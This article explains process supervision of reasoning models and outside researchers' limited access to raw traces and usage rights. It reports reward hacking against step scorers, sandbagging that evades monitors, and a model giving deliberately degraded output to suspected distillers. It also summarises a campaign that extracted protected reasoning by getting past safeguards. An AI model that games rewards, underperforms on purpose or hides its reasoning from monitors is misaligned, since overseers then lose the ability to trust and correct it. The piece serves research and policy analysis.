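# Research access to frontier reasoning models for process supervision

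## What is process supervision, and what does access to a model consist of?

Process supervision means scoring or rewarding the individual steps by which an AI model reaches an answer, whereas outcome supervision scores only the final answer. The difference matters most for reasoning models, which are language models trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model's raw trace, also called its chain of thought, is the exact text it generates before its answer, and anyone who wants to judge the steps needs to read it.

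Outsiders usually cannot read the raw reasoning traces of the most capable models. The developers run these models on their own servers, sell access through an interface, and often show a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewrite of the trace. Other developers publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and then run the models, inspect them and train them further.

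### From a question to a trace and an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it produces the trace in the same way as the answer. *What Is Reasoning*, a blog post, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. The model first generates a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, writes the trace there, then opens a "final" channel and writes the answer. Software outside the model detects the markers and sends the two texts to different places, so the provider can choose whether to show users the trace.

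*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed public account of how training produces such traces. DeepSeek started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it a template with one pair of tags for its reasoning and another for its answer. The model made 16 complete attempts at each training question. A program checked each result by comparing a maths answer with the reference answer or running code against test cases. Attempts received one reward for passing this check and another, equally weighted, for using the tags properly. Training that bases the reward on an automatic check of the final result is called verifiable-reward training. DeepSeek named the resulting model R1-Zero.

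The training procedure turns the 16 rewards into a signal by comparing each attempt with its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its "advantage" is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags correctly and four reach the right answer. Each of those four gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other twelve gets about −0.6. Training makes the four more likely and the twelve less likely. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the trace, so a correct attempt with a mistake partway through gets the same advantage as one without mistakes.

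No grader assessed the quality of R1-Zero's steps, but training still changed them a great deal. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it went back over earlier work. DeepSeek attributes the longer traces solely to the model's own adaptation, but it also doubled the maximum length of an attempt late in training and reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

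R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. A developer may thus reward a trace for reasons unrelated to whether its steps are right.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

In a small example problem, a bakery fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 20 rolls in the morning, and sells the rest in the afternoon at $2 each. How much does it earn in the afternoon? The bakery starts with 48 rolls and has 28 left after the morning, so it earns $56. A model might write the following:

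| Step | What the model writes | Correct on its own? | All steps so far correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 46 rolls | No | No |
| 2 | 46 − 20 = 28 rolls left | No | No |
| 3 | 28 × $2 = $56 | Yes | No |

The first error lowers the count by two and the second raises it by two, so they cancel. An outcome check compares $56 with $56 and gives full marks. Training with verifiable rewards would then make the model slightly more likely to write "4 × 12 = 46". A step-by-step check fails the solution at the first line.

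The last two columns differ on step 3, where the arithmetic is correct but the basis for it is unsound. Anyone who collects step labels has to choose a convention for such cases, and the two experiments that founded this line of work used different ones.

### The founding experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind describe their work as the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained one version of the model to imitate human-written solutions, which supervises every step. They started another version from five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions, filtered only by whether the final answer was right.

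The team reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human raters judged the steps on 200 problems per model. For each test problem, the model generated 96 solutions, and the team picked one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from final answers alone, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on the steps and scores each step.

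| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human steps | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human steps | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

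The two kinds of training give similar results when judged by answers, but not when judged by steps. One solution from the outcome-trained model, about a man who changes his face mask, claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer of 12. The trace figures are noisy. Depending on whether one rater or both had to mark an error, the 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the 11.4% from 4.8% to 18.0%.

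To train the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and every step from there on counted as incorrect (the last column of the bakery table). This gave 9,856 step labels. The outcome-supervised reward model trained only on final-answer labels, but its scores agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They also warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, a bad process can improve the outcome. For example, a system that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings from them.

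Six months later, OpenAI researchers returned to the question with a stronger model, far more labels and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked the steps of model-written solutions in order as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To use the labellers' time well, the team mainly showed them "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong.

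To test the reward models, a fixed generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, a reward model picked the best one, and a program checked the chosen solution's final answer. The PRM scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each step. If it gave the three bakery steps 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the solution would score 0.018, while three steps at 0.95 would score 0.86. The PRM's choices were correct on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

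That comparison was uneven because the two reward models had trained on different solutions, the outcome-supervised one on about ten times as many. So Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. This is good evidence that training on step labels makes a reward model better at choosing solutions to problems of this kind. The evidence about the reasoning itself is weaker, because Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and did not measure trace error as the DeepMind team had.

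OpenAI published the PRM800K labels but not the model. The generator and the large reward models were all fine-tuned from the base GPT-4 model, which OpenAI has never released. Outsiders can train a new PRM on PRM800K, and the dataset has been very useful to outside research. But its labels mark the mistakes of one closed model from early 2023, and outsiders cannot generate new solutions with that model or rerun the large-scale experiment.

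### Choosing, rewarding and watching

*Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, credits the result to "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". It lists as safety benefits that process supervision directly rewards the model for reasoning that humans endorse and is more likely to produce reasoning that people can interpret. In the paper's experiment, however, OpenAI deliberately did not train the generator by reinforcement learning, and used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions. The benefits in the announcement apply to training the generator on step scores, which the experiment did not test.

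Using a PRM to choose among finished solutions doesn't change the generator, so a flawed PRM can only lead to a bad choice of solution. This method takes extra computing power for every question, because the generator has to write many solutions for the PRM to compare.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rewarding steps during training, which changes the model. At each step, their model proposed 96 candidates and the PRM picked the best one to continue from. The model then trained on the finished solutions. Final-answer error was 12.9% and trace error was 3.8%, about the same as when an outcome-supervised reward model ranked whole solutions (12.7% and 3.4%). The danger is reward hacking, where a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task better. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model optimised directly on a PRM's scores can exploit systematic flaws in the PRM, and DeepSeek gave the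 same reason for using no learned reward model, whether process or outcome, when it trained R1-Zero. Later researchers have looked for cheaper or more reliable sources of step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists automatic labelling, estimates from eventual outcomes for agents that act over many steps, and formal proof-checking tools.

Watching means reading traces to catch misbehaviour, without using the verdict as a reward in training. It depends on monitorability, which is how well an observer who reads the raw trace can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations across 24 test environments, some of which test whether a monitor can spot deception or cheating. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs, although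 one test of sycophancy gave very low scores. OpenAI could read its own models' traces, and for comparison it used outside models whose full traces are accessible.

Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is how far the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its internal computation and never be written out. A developer also cannot freely combine monitoring the reasoning with rewarding it, because penalizing incriminating text may teach a model to omit that text.

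### The layers of access

Each of these uses requires the model's developer to provide something different. The layers of access below are ordered from what any customer gets to what normally stays inside the company.

| Layer | What the researcher receives | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The final text | Measuring accuracy; testing behaviour under varied prompts |
| Reasoning summaries | The provider's rewriting of the trace | Seeing the rough course of the reasoning |
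| Raw traces | The exact text before the answer | Labelling steps; testing a PRM on the model's own mistakes; monitoring |
| Token probabilities and control over sampling | The likelihood of each possible next token; the power to fix part of a trace and let the model continue | Editing or deleting a step and measuring the effect on the answer; estimating a step's value from many continuations |
| Activations | The internal values that the model computes for each token | Comparing the written step with the internal computation |
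| Gradients and further training | The direction in which each weight would have to move to change an output; the power to move it | Rewarding steps and observing what the model learns |
| Training record | The developer's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights at points in training), training data, reward code, graders and logs | Finding when a habit appeared and which reward or data produced it |

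The literature on auditing AI systems uses broader categories of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as token probabilities), white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning) and "outside-the-box" access (data, code, documentation and internal test results). This scheme predates the first commercial reasoning models and has no separate category for reasoning traces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines chain of thought and notes that it can reveal capabilities and risks that final outputs do not. For process supervision, the step from summary to raw trace is probably the most important in the table, because without the raw trace there is no exact text to label.

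Developers need not grant the layers of access in a fixed order. A developer could open its training data to a researcher and still withhold the weights. It could also offer what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, where researchers run any analysis they like on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy its parameters. Details within a layer matter too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes in its deepest level fine-tuning with a custom loss function, which defines the quantity that training tries to reduce. A researcher who wants to reward steps needs to customize the loss function, so a service that only accepts example questions and answers would not be enough.

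Access to a model's weights does not include the record of its training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access more broadly than Casper and colleagues do, including the training procedure and source code, but notes that even this typically leaves out the training data. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and its paper gives the learning rate, the number of attempts per question and the 10,400 training steps. Yet *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a long outside study of the model family's reasoning, describes R1-Zero's training data only as coming "from unknown sources". The final weights also don't show how the model changed during training. Outsiders know that the traces lengthened when DeepSeek raised the length limit only because DeepSeek reported it.

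The problem is worse with a distilled model, which has learned to imitate a stronger model's outputs, often its raw traces. DeepSeek published several distilled models alongside R1. To explain a pattern in such a model's traces, a researcher may also need the stronger model's training record. Fully open models come closest to solving this problem because they are released with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

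## What do commercial interfaces show of a model's reasoning, and on what terms?

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It showed customers a summary written by a second model and withheld the raw trace, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace.

Hiding the trace can help with monitoring because a company has to keep offensive or dangerous text out of any trace the public can read, and the trace then no longer records everything the model would otherwise have written. Landymore's news report *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, which uses o1's code name, summarises OpenAI's argument that hiding the trace meant the company could leave it unfiltered and its own developers could read it raw. Hiding the trace may also improve the user experience. The traces of open-weight models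 can be long and confusing, and *What Is Reasoning* suggests that this is probably a good reason to keep them apart from what users normally see.

Neither reason is a strong argument against showing traces to researchers. Researchers don't mind long, confusing text, and reading a trace doesn't change how the model reasons unless the developer then trains on the reader's complaints. The competitive reason is stronger, because any trace shared outside the company can end up in a rival's training data, whoever requested it.

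OpenAI enforced the decision immediately. Users reported that the company had emailed them to say it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and that they could lose access to the model after further violations. Some users guessed that the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning, and others blamed the word "reasoning" alone, according to Landymore, who cites the news site Ars Technica. Simon Willison, who builds software on language models, objected that hiding how a model had evaluated his prompt felt "like a big step backwards".

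### What customers receive in late 2026

Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer fully disclose their models' reasoning steps. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that all three return the reasoning in encrypted form. A model working on a long task over many requests needs its earlier reasoning each time. To avoid storing that text, the provider encrypts it and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request, so the customer has a copy of the reasoning but cannot read it.

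| Model | Readable reasoning | Reasoning carried between requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models | A summary | Encrypted block |
| Anthropic's Claude | Less than the full trace | Encrypted block |
| Google's Gemini | Less than the full trace | Encrypted block |
| DeepSeek-R1, run from its public weights | The full raw trace | Plain text |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, run from its public weights | The full raw trace | Plain text |

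OpenAI appears twice in the table because it hides the reasoning traces of the models it sells but also releases open-weight models, whose traces it cannot hide. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can also see the probability of each token and write the start of a response for the model to continue.

Newer OpenAI models restrict what a customer can do even with the encrypted block. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched in November 2026, tie each block to the conversation that produced it. If the customer edits an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that came after it, and older models cannot read the two new models' reasoning at all, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report. These limits rule out a simple experiment that a researcher could otherwise run without being able to read the reasoning. The researcher would change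 one number in the question, keep the old reasoning in place, and check whether the answer follows the new question or the old reasoning.

OpenAI lets business customers train some of its models further. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists it among the companies that offer distillation tools to enterprise customers, and Techzine reports that OpenAI was encouraging developers to distil its leading models through its own interface in October 2024, a month after the o1 decision. So the company's objection is to distillation it has not authorised.

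### Why a trace is worth copying

CNAS points out that a developer who distils a model can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. The student, the model in training, learns little from an answer alone. In the bakery problem of the previous section, "$56" shows it only the end of the solution, while "4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 20 = 28, 28 × $2 = $56" shows it what to do at each stage. In a hard problem, the trace also includes the false starts and the point at which the stronger model abandoned them. In its post *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026), OpenAI says it guards traces because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Its own experiment on students trained with traces or summaries gave a less uniform result than that argument suggests.

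A researcher who labels steps for process supervision wants the exact text of the model's reasoning, in order and including the mistakes, and so does a rival who wants to train on it. A summary drops much of this detail, which makes it safer to publish but less useful to the researcher.

Developers can also show the trace but make it less useful as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way of choosing the model's tokens so that a student model learns less from the text, while the teacher model still solves the problems. On MATH and GSM8K, the problem sets from the founding experiments, students trained on these traces did significantly worse than students trained on ordinarily sampled traces from an equally accurate teacher. In an example from a talk on the paper, the teacher's accuracy is 80% and the student's falls from 62% to about 45%. Most of the altered traces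 look reasonable, but some contain odd fragments, such as computer protocol codes in a word problem about middle-school students. The speaker expected that people could get around the method with filters.

Such traces might be worse than none for anyone labelling steps, because the method would have inserted some of the errors, and a PRM trained on the labels would partly learn to recognise the method. A researcher would at least need to know that the developer was using it.

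### The extraction campaign of July 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed an organised attempt to obtain the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI calls this text "protected reasoning" and defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. The operators manipulated model interactions so that the hidden text appeared in readable form, without breaking the encryption or accessing stored conversations.

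The activity began on 1 July at low volume. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with the relevant pattern from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, then found related activity across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it shut the campaign down by 28 July. It attributes a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but does not know whether a single actor directed all the operators.

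OpenAI did not disclose how much reasoning the operators got. Tom's Hardware notes that the company gave no success rate, did not name the models targeted and did not say how many of the accounts had links to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. There is good evidence that people tried to extract traces on a large scale, but little public evidence about what any rival model gained.

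Enforcement can catch the wrong people. On the two peak days, users averaged about four requests each, fewer than a student would send in a small class project. A company that looked only at each account's volume would have missed the campaign, so it has to look for suspicious wording and for links between accounts. Researchers who study reasoning use much of the same vocabulary. *What Is Reasoning*, a post that explains how traces work, was spell-checked with Kimi after an OpenAI model's safety filters refused the request.

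Independent researchers had meanwhile found related weaknesses and reported them privately. They tested the systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and the researchers could no longer repeat the attack after the three companies acknowledged the report. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses.

By November, OpenAI had strengthened its defences and measured the effect with automated attacks:

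| Target of the attack | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's post and the second from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that six attacker models took part and adapted their attempts to the target's responses. This is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But OpenAI designed it, ran it and published the result, and a person with a new idea might do better than the six models. The 54.0% means that the safeguards on OpenAI's flagship model of September failed against more than half of these attacks.

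A low success rate for attackers also doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the same filters block. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation. If even one in a hundred of those accounts were flagged wrongly, tens to hundreds of innocent users would be affected each week.

### OpenAI's rules on training other models

Researchers who cannot get a closed model's reasoning traces may still want to use the model as a labeller, because human step labels are expensive and a strong model can mark thousands of solutions overnight. Whether this is allowed depends on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which the company revised in October with effect from 20 November.

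Under the revised policy, customers must not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to produce training material or signals for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". OpenAI then lists what it means:

- creating training data, tasks, rubrics or reinforcement-learning environments;
- providing feedback for training, including labels, scores, rankings, preferences, rewards and corrections;
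- selecting, filtering or validating training data, tasks or trajectories (records of a model's attempts).

The listed activities appear to be those that process supervision involves. The list also applies to someone who does the work for another party and never trains the resulting model, and to evaluation outputs later used for training. A separate clause forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards.

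The ban on helping competitors is older than the list. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with the company's products, but included an exception that matters a great deal for PRMs. Customers could use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", so long as nobody distributed those models or sold them to third parties. OpenAI kept this exception in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, the contract for business and developer accounts, under the name "Permitted Exception", and the new usage policy still allows it under that name. However, *OpenAI business terms* (2026), from the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists a newer version of the agreement dated 1 January 2026, and a researcher who means to rely on the exception should check its wording there.

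Suppose that a university group collects 10,000 solutions written by an open-weight model, pays for access to one of OpenAI's closed models, and has it mark every step as right or wrong. What the group may do next depends on the use, assuming that the exception still reads as it did in May 2025:

| What the group does with the marks | Likely position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Measures how accurate an existing PRM is | Allowed | OpenAI permits research, evaluation and benchmarking, provided that nobody later trains a substitute on the marks |
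| Trains a PRM and keeps it in the laboratory | Probably allowed | A PRM sorts steps into right and wrong, which makes it a kind of classifier |
| Publishes that PRM | Unclear | Distribution ends the exception, so the question becomes whether the PRM is a substitute for an OpenAI model |
| Publishes the marks as a dataset | Unclear | Others could train substitutes on them, whatever the group intended |
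| Uses the PRM to train a general reasoning model for release | Probably a breach | Many people would use such a model in place of OpenAI's |

The third row is the one most academics would care about, since a PRM that nobody else can download is hard to check or build on. OpenAI's policy doesn't define "alternatives" or "substitutes", so one could argue either that a small step-scorer for school mathematics replaces nothing the company sells or that it replaces the step-marking service the group has just paid for.

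The policy also does not settle whether "intended" refers to the developer's purpose or the model's likely use. A student might train a seven-billion-parameter model to test whether step rewards reduce trace error, with no thought of competing with anyone. If the student then publishes the weights, as good practice in the field requires, strangers may use the model as a free alternative.

There is another gap between the second row and the last. If the exception allows a laboratory to build a private PRM from OpenAI's outputs, that PRM's scores are not strictly OpenAI's outputs, so someone could argue that the ban does not cover using them as rewards. But OpenAI forbids using its models to "prepare" training signals as well as to supply them, and a cautious university lawyer would probably assume that this covers the private PRM's scores too.

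These rules contain no general research exemption. OpenAI permits research "within these boundaries", so research is subject to the restrictions, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add no exemption. The company offers case-by-case exceptions for specific partners. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and any permission covers only that partner and that use. A professor could apply, but a doctoral student with a deadline would more likely use another labeller.

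In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI assigns ownership of the outputs to the customer, but a customer who breaks the usage policies can lose access, sometimes without notice. The agreement normally protects each side from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaches the restrictions on use loses that protection. Few universities would want to take these risks for a set of step labels.

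### How Anthropic and Google compare

Anthropic and Google also object to competitors training on their models' outputs. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that both companies, like OpenAI, had detected Chinese firms distilling their models and had judged this a breach of their terms because the firms aimed to train directly competing models. Google prohibits developers from using Gemini to develop models that compete with it. This rule raises the same question about a published PRM as OpenAI's does, but it is less detailed, so the question is harder to answer.

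The companies also respond differently to suspected distillers. OpenAI has warned, restricted and banned accounts. According to Techzine, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can respond to an apparent distillation attempt by concealing how it reached its answer and giving deliberately unhelpful output, with no block or ban to alert the customer. This may be worse for research. Someone who sends 10,000 solutions for step-by-step marking looks rather like a distiller, and if banned, they would at least know that something had gone wrong. If the labels were quietly degraded instead, they would go straight into the PRM. One precaution is to mix in steps with known correct labels, for instance from PRM800K, and watch whether the model's accuracy on them drops.

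### Should researchers have an exemption?

The developers' public case rests mainly on safety. A student model can pick up a teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and would then help with requests that the teacher refuses. OpenAI is most concerned about cybersecurity and biology, where the same skills serve both defenders and attackers. It argues that even harmless outputs, such as help with defensive coding, may teach a student skills that carry over to attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies support, makes the same case in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It adds that it does not want to discourage legitimate uses, including authorised distillation.

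Another argument against a broad research exemption is that it would make the terms harder to enforce. The July campaign ran through thousands of ordinary-looking accounts, and Anthropic has described three Chinese firms using more than 24,000 accounts between them. With such an exemption, people running accounts like these would claim to be researchers, and the company would have little way of telling whether they were.

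Researchers reply that distillation is normal and that open science depends on it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a developer of the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, calls distillation an industry-standard technique and the use of closed models for it a long-standing grey area. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with open training data for the later stages, are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Olmo itself is distilled from a mix of open and closed models. Olmo is important for process supervision because it is among the few fully open model families, and outsiders depend on these to study questions about training data. If Ai2 built its next Olmo partly on OpenAI's outputs, it would now have to explain why a general-purpose language model is not an alternative to OpenAI's.

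The safety argument is persuasive for large-scale copying of a frontier model's abilities, especially in cybersecurity. It is much weaker for a few thousand right-or-wrong marks on algebra problems, which contain almost nothing that could help an attacker. But OpenAI's policy covers both, because it sets no threshold of scale and makes no distinction by subject. The enforcement argument does not justify such a broad rule either, since a university can prove who it is and sign a contract. A standing licence for small, non-commercial projects, open to any accredited institution, would address most of the developers' worry with little burden on them.

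In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues similarly asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly, or close their accounts. OpenAI's current usage policies and service terms contain no such general promise, and "unsolicited safety testing" is on the list of forbidden uses. OpenAI does not explain what makes a test unsolicited, so it is hard to say whether the researchers who reported the July weaknesses would break the rule if they repeated their work today, although the company accepted their findings and fixed the flaws.

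Even if every developer adopted the safe harbour, it would protect only part of the work in process supervision. It was designed for people who probe a model and report what they find. Someone who wants to train a PRM on a closed model's labels and publish it also needs permission to use the outputs this way, which is harder for a company worried about distillation to grant.

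## What can researchers not do with answers and summaries alone?

A researcher with only answers and summaries lacks the text that a PRM has to score, even if the developer permits them to train and publish one. In a process-supervision study, researchers need the raw trace to collect solutions, split them into steps, label the steps, train a scorer on the labels, and test whether changing a step changes the answer.

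### Where each stage of a study fails

Researchers sometimes receive no reasoning summary at all. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on European Court of Human Rights cases under three prompt settings. The reasoning summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of calls, although OpenAI had billed thousands of reasoning tokens for them. Depending on the setting, the hidden reasoning took 1,700 to 3,500 tokens, while the visible assessment took 1,000 to 1,300. The study scored only the visible assessments because even the summaries that arrived might misrepresent the reasoning.

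When researchers do get a summary, its sentences are not the model's steps. Suppose the summary of the bakery solution reads, "The model worked out how many rolls were left and multiplied by the price." This sentence covers two wrong steps and a correct one, yet contains no error. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may add unsupported claims or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper presents these effects as possibilities and does not measure them.

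An annotator who labels a summary is partly grading the summariser. If the model wrote "4 × 12 = 46" and the summariser changes it to 48, the annotator marks a wrong step as right. The annotator also attributes an error to the model if the summariser introduced it.

A scorer trained on these labels learns to recognise bad summaries. It could still help choose among finished solutions if each came with a summary. But customers could not repeat the DeepMind experiment in which a PRM picked the best of 96 candidates at every step, because they cannot stop a hidden trace after a given step and choose how it continues.

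Researchers cannot do the last task, changing a step to see whether the answer changes, without control of the trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that if the answer hardly changes after such edits, the trace is weak evidence about the underlying computation. Customers cannot edit a closed model's encrypted reasoning. They can paste an altered summary into a new prompt, but that only shows how the model treats text from a user.

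### How many mistakes a summary hides

Suppose there are 1,000 solutions of ten steps each, of which 300 contain exactly one wrong step and 700 are sound. Each summary keeps four of the ten steps, chosen at random and copied word for word, and the annotator judges every step it keeps perfectly. The summaries include the wrong step for about 120 of the 300 faulty solutions. The annotator finds those 120 and passes the other 180 along with the 700 sound ones, so about one in five of the solutions that pass is faulty.

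Some of the surviving steps would also be mislabeled. Under the DeepMind convention, every step after the first mistake counts as incorrect. If mistakes are equally likely at any position, then in the 180 solutions whose wrong step is missing, an average of two of the four surviving steps come after it. The annotator would therefore mark about 360 incorrect steps as correct.

Real summaries don't choose steps at random, and the result depends heavily on what they favour:

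| Chance that the summary keeps the wrong step | Faulty solutions found | Faulty solutions passed as sound | Share of passed solutions that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 240 | 26% |
| 40% | 120 | 180 | 20% |
| 80% | 240 | 60 | 8% |

A summariser that keeps only the argument leading to the answer could preserve some kinds of error less often than chance. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three closed models write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions, then used labels from physicists and AI models to identify the first false step, if any, in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. In 15 of those 24, the error was in a side claim or in a passage that the model was exploring or later repaired. A summary of the main argument would probably omit all 15 errors.

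The same summariser could do better than chance on the 83 solutions with a wrong answer, because each contains at least one mistake on the path to the answer. A later step can also reveal a mistake in a step that the summary left out. In the bakery problem, for example, a reader can tell from "46 − 20" that the multiplication went wrong. But a researcher without the raw traces cannot tell which row of the table applies.

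There are few direct comparisons of real summaries with raw traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the hidden reasoning of Claude models on programming problems was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary covered only a closing passage about how to format the answer. This ratio makes the table's first row seem plausible, although a summary a fifth as long may keep more than a fifth of the steps, since one sentence can condense several.

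Other comparisons measure how well readers solve problems or predict whether an answer is correct. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with either just a model's answer, its full trace or a summary. People who saw the summary solved the problems about as well as people who saw only the answer, but this is little evidence of whether they could have found a wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues cite a test by Algaba and colleagues, *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (2026), in which readers predicted whether an answer was correct. How much a summary or trace helped depended substantially on whether the reader could see the prompt and on how strong the reader was.

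Researchers learn even less from answers without summaries. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and looked for admissions that the hints had influenced them. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the trace contained an admission, and more than 90% for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model.

### Asking the model to show its reasoning

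Researchers can try to get around this problem by asking the model to write its reasoning in the visible answer, as Yeadon and colleagues did to get their numbered solutions. This works well for studying written solutions but is less suitable for studying hidden reasoning. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared the two kinds of text in six open and proprietary reasoning models. For some models, one or two features, such as backtracking or self-talk, distinguished the two with over 90% accuracy.

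The difference was especially large when the models knew that a monitor was reading. In an experiment on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, Claude Sonnet 4 escaped detection in 47% of cases when it reasoned in its visible answer and in 8% when its reasoning was hidden, as it usually is. A researcher who labelled only the visible reasoning would understand the hidden reasoning poorly, at least when the model has something to conceal.

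Questioning the model afterwards has a similar weakness. OpenAI asked its reasoning models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This helped monitors that could read the new trace more than monitors that saw only the new answer, though the company calls these results preliminary. Outside researchers see only the answer and perhaps a summary, so they get the less useful version of the method.

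Researchers also cannot verify that text recovered from a closed model is its actual reasoning because, as Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, the real trace is unavailable for direct comparison. The text might instead be a plausible account composed for the occasion, so any step labels on it would be open to the same doubt.

### Results that nobody can repeat

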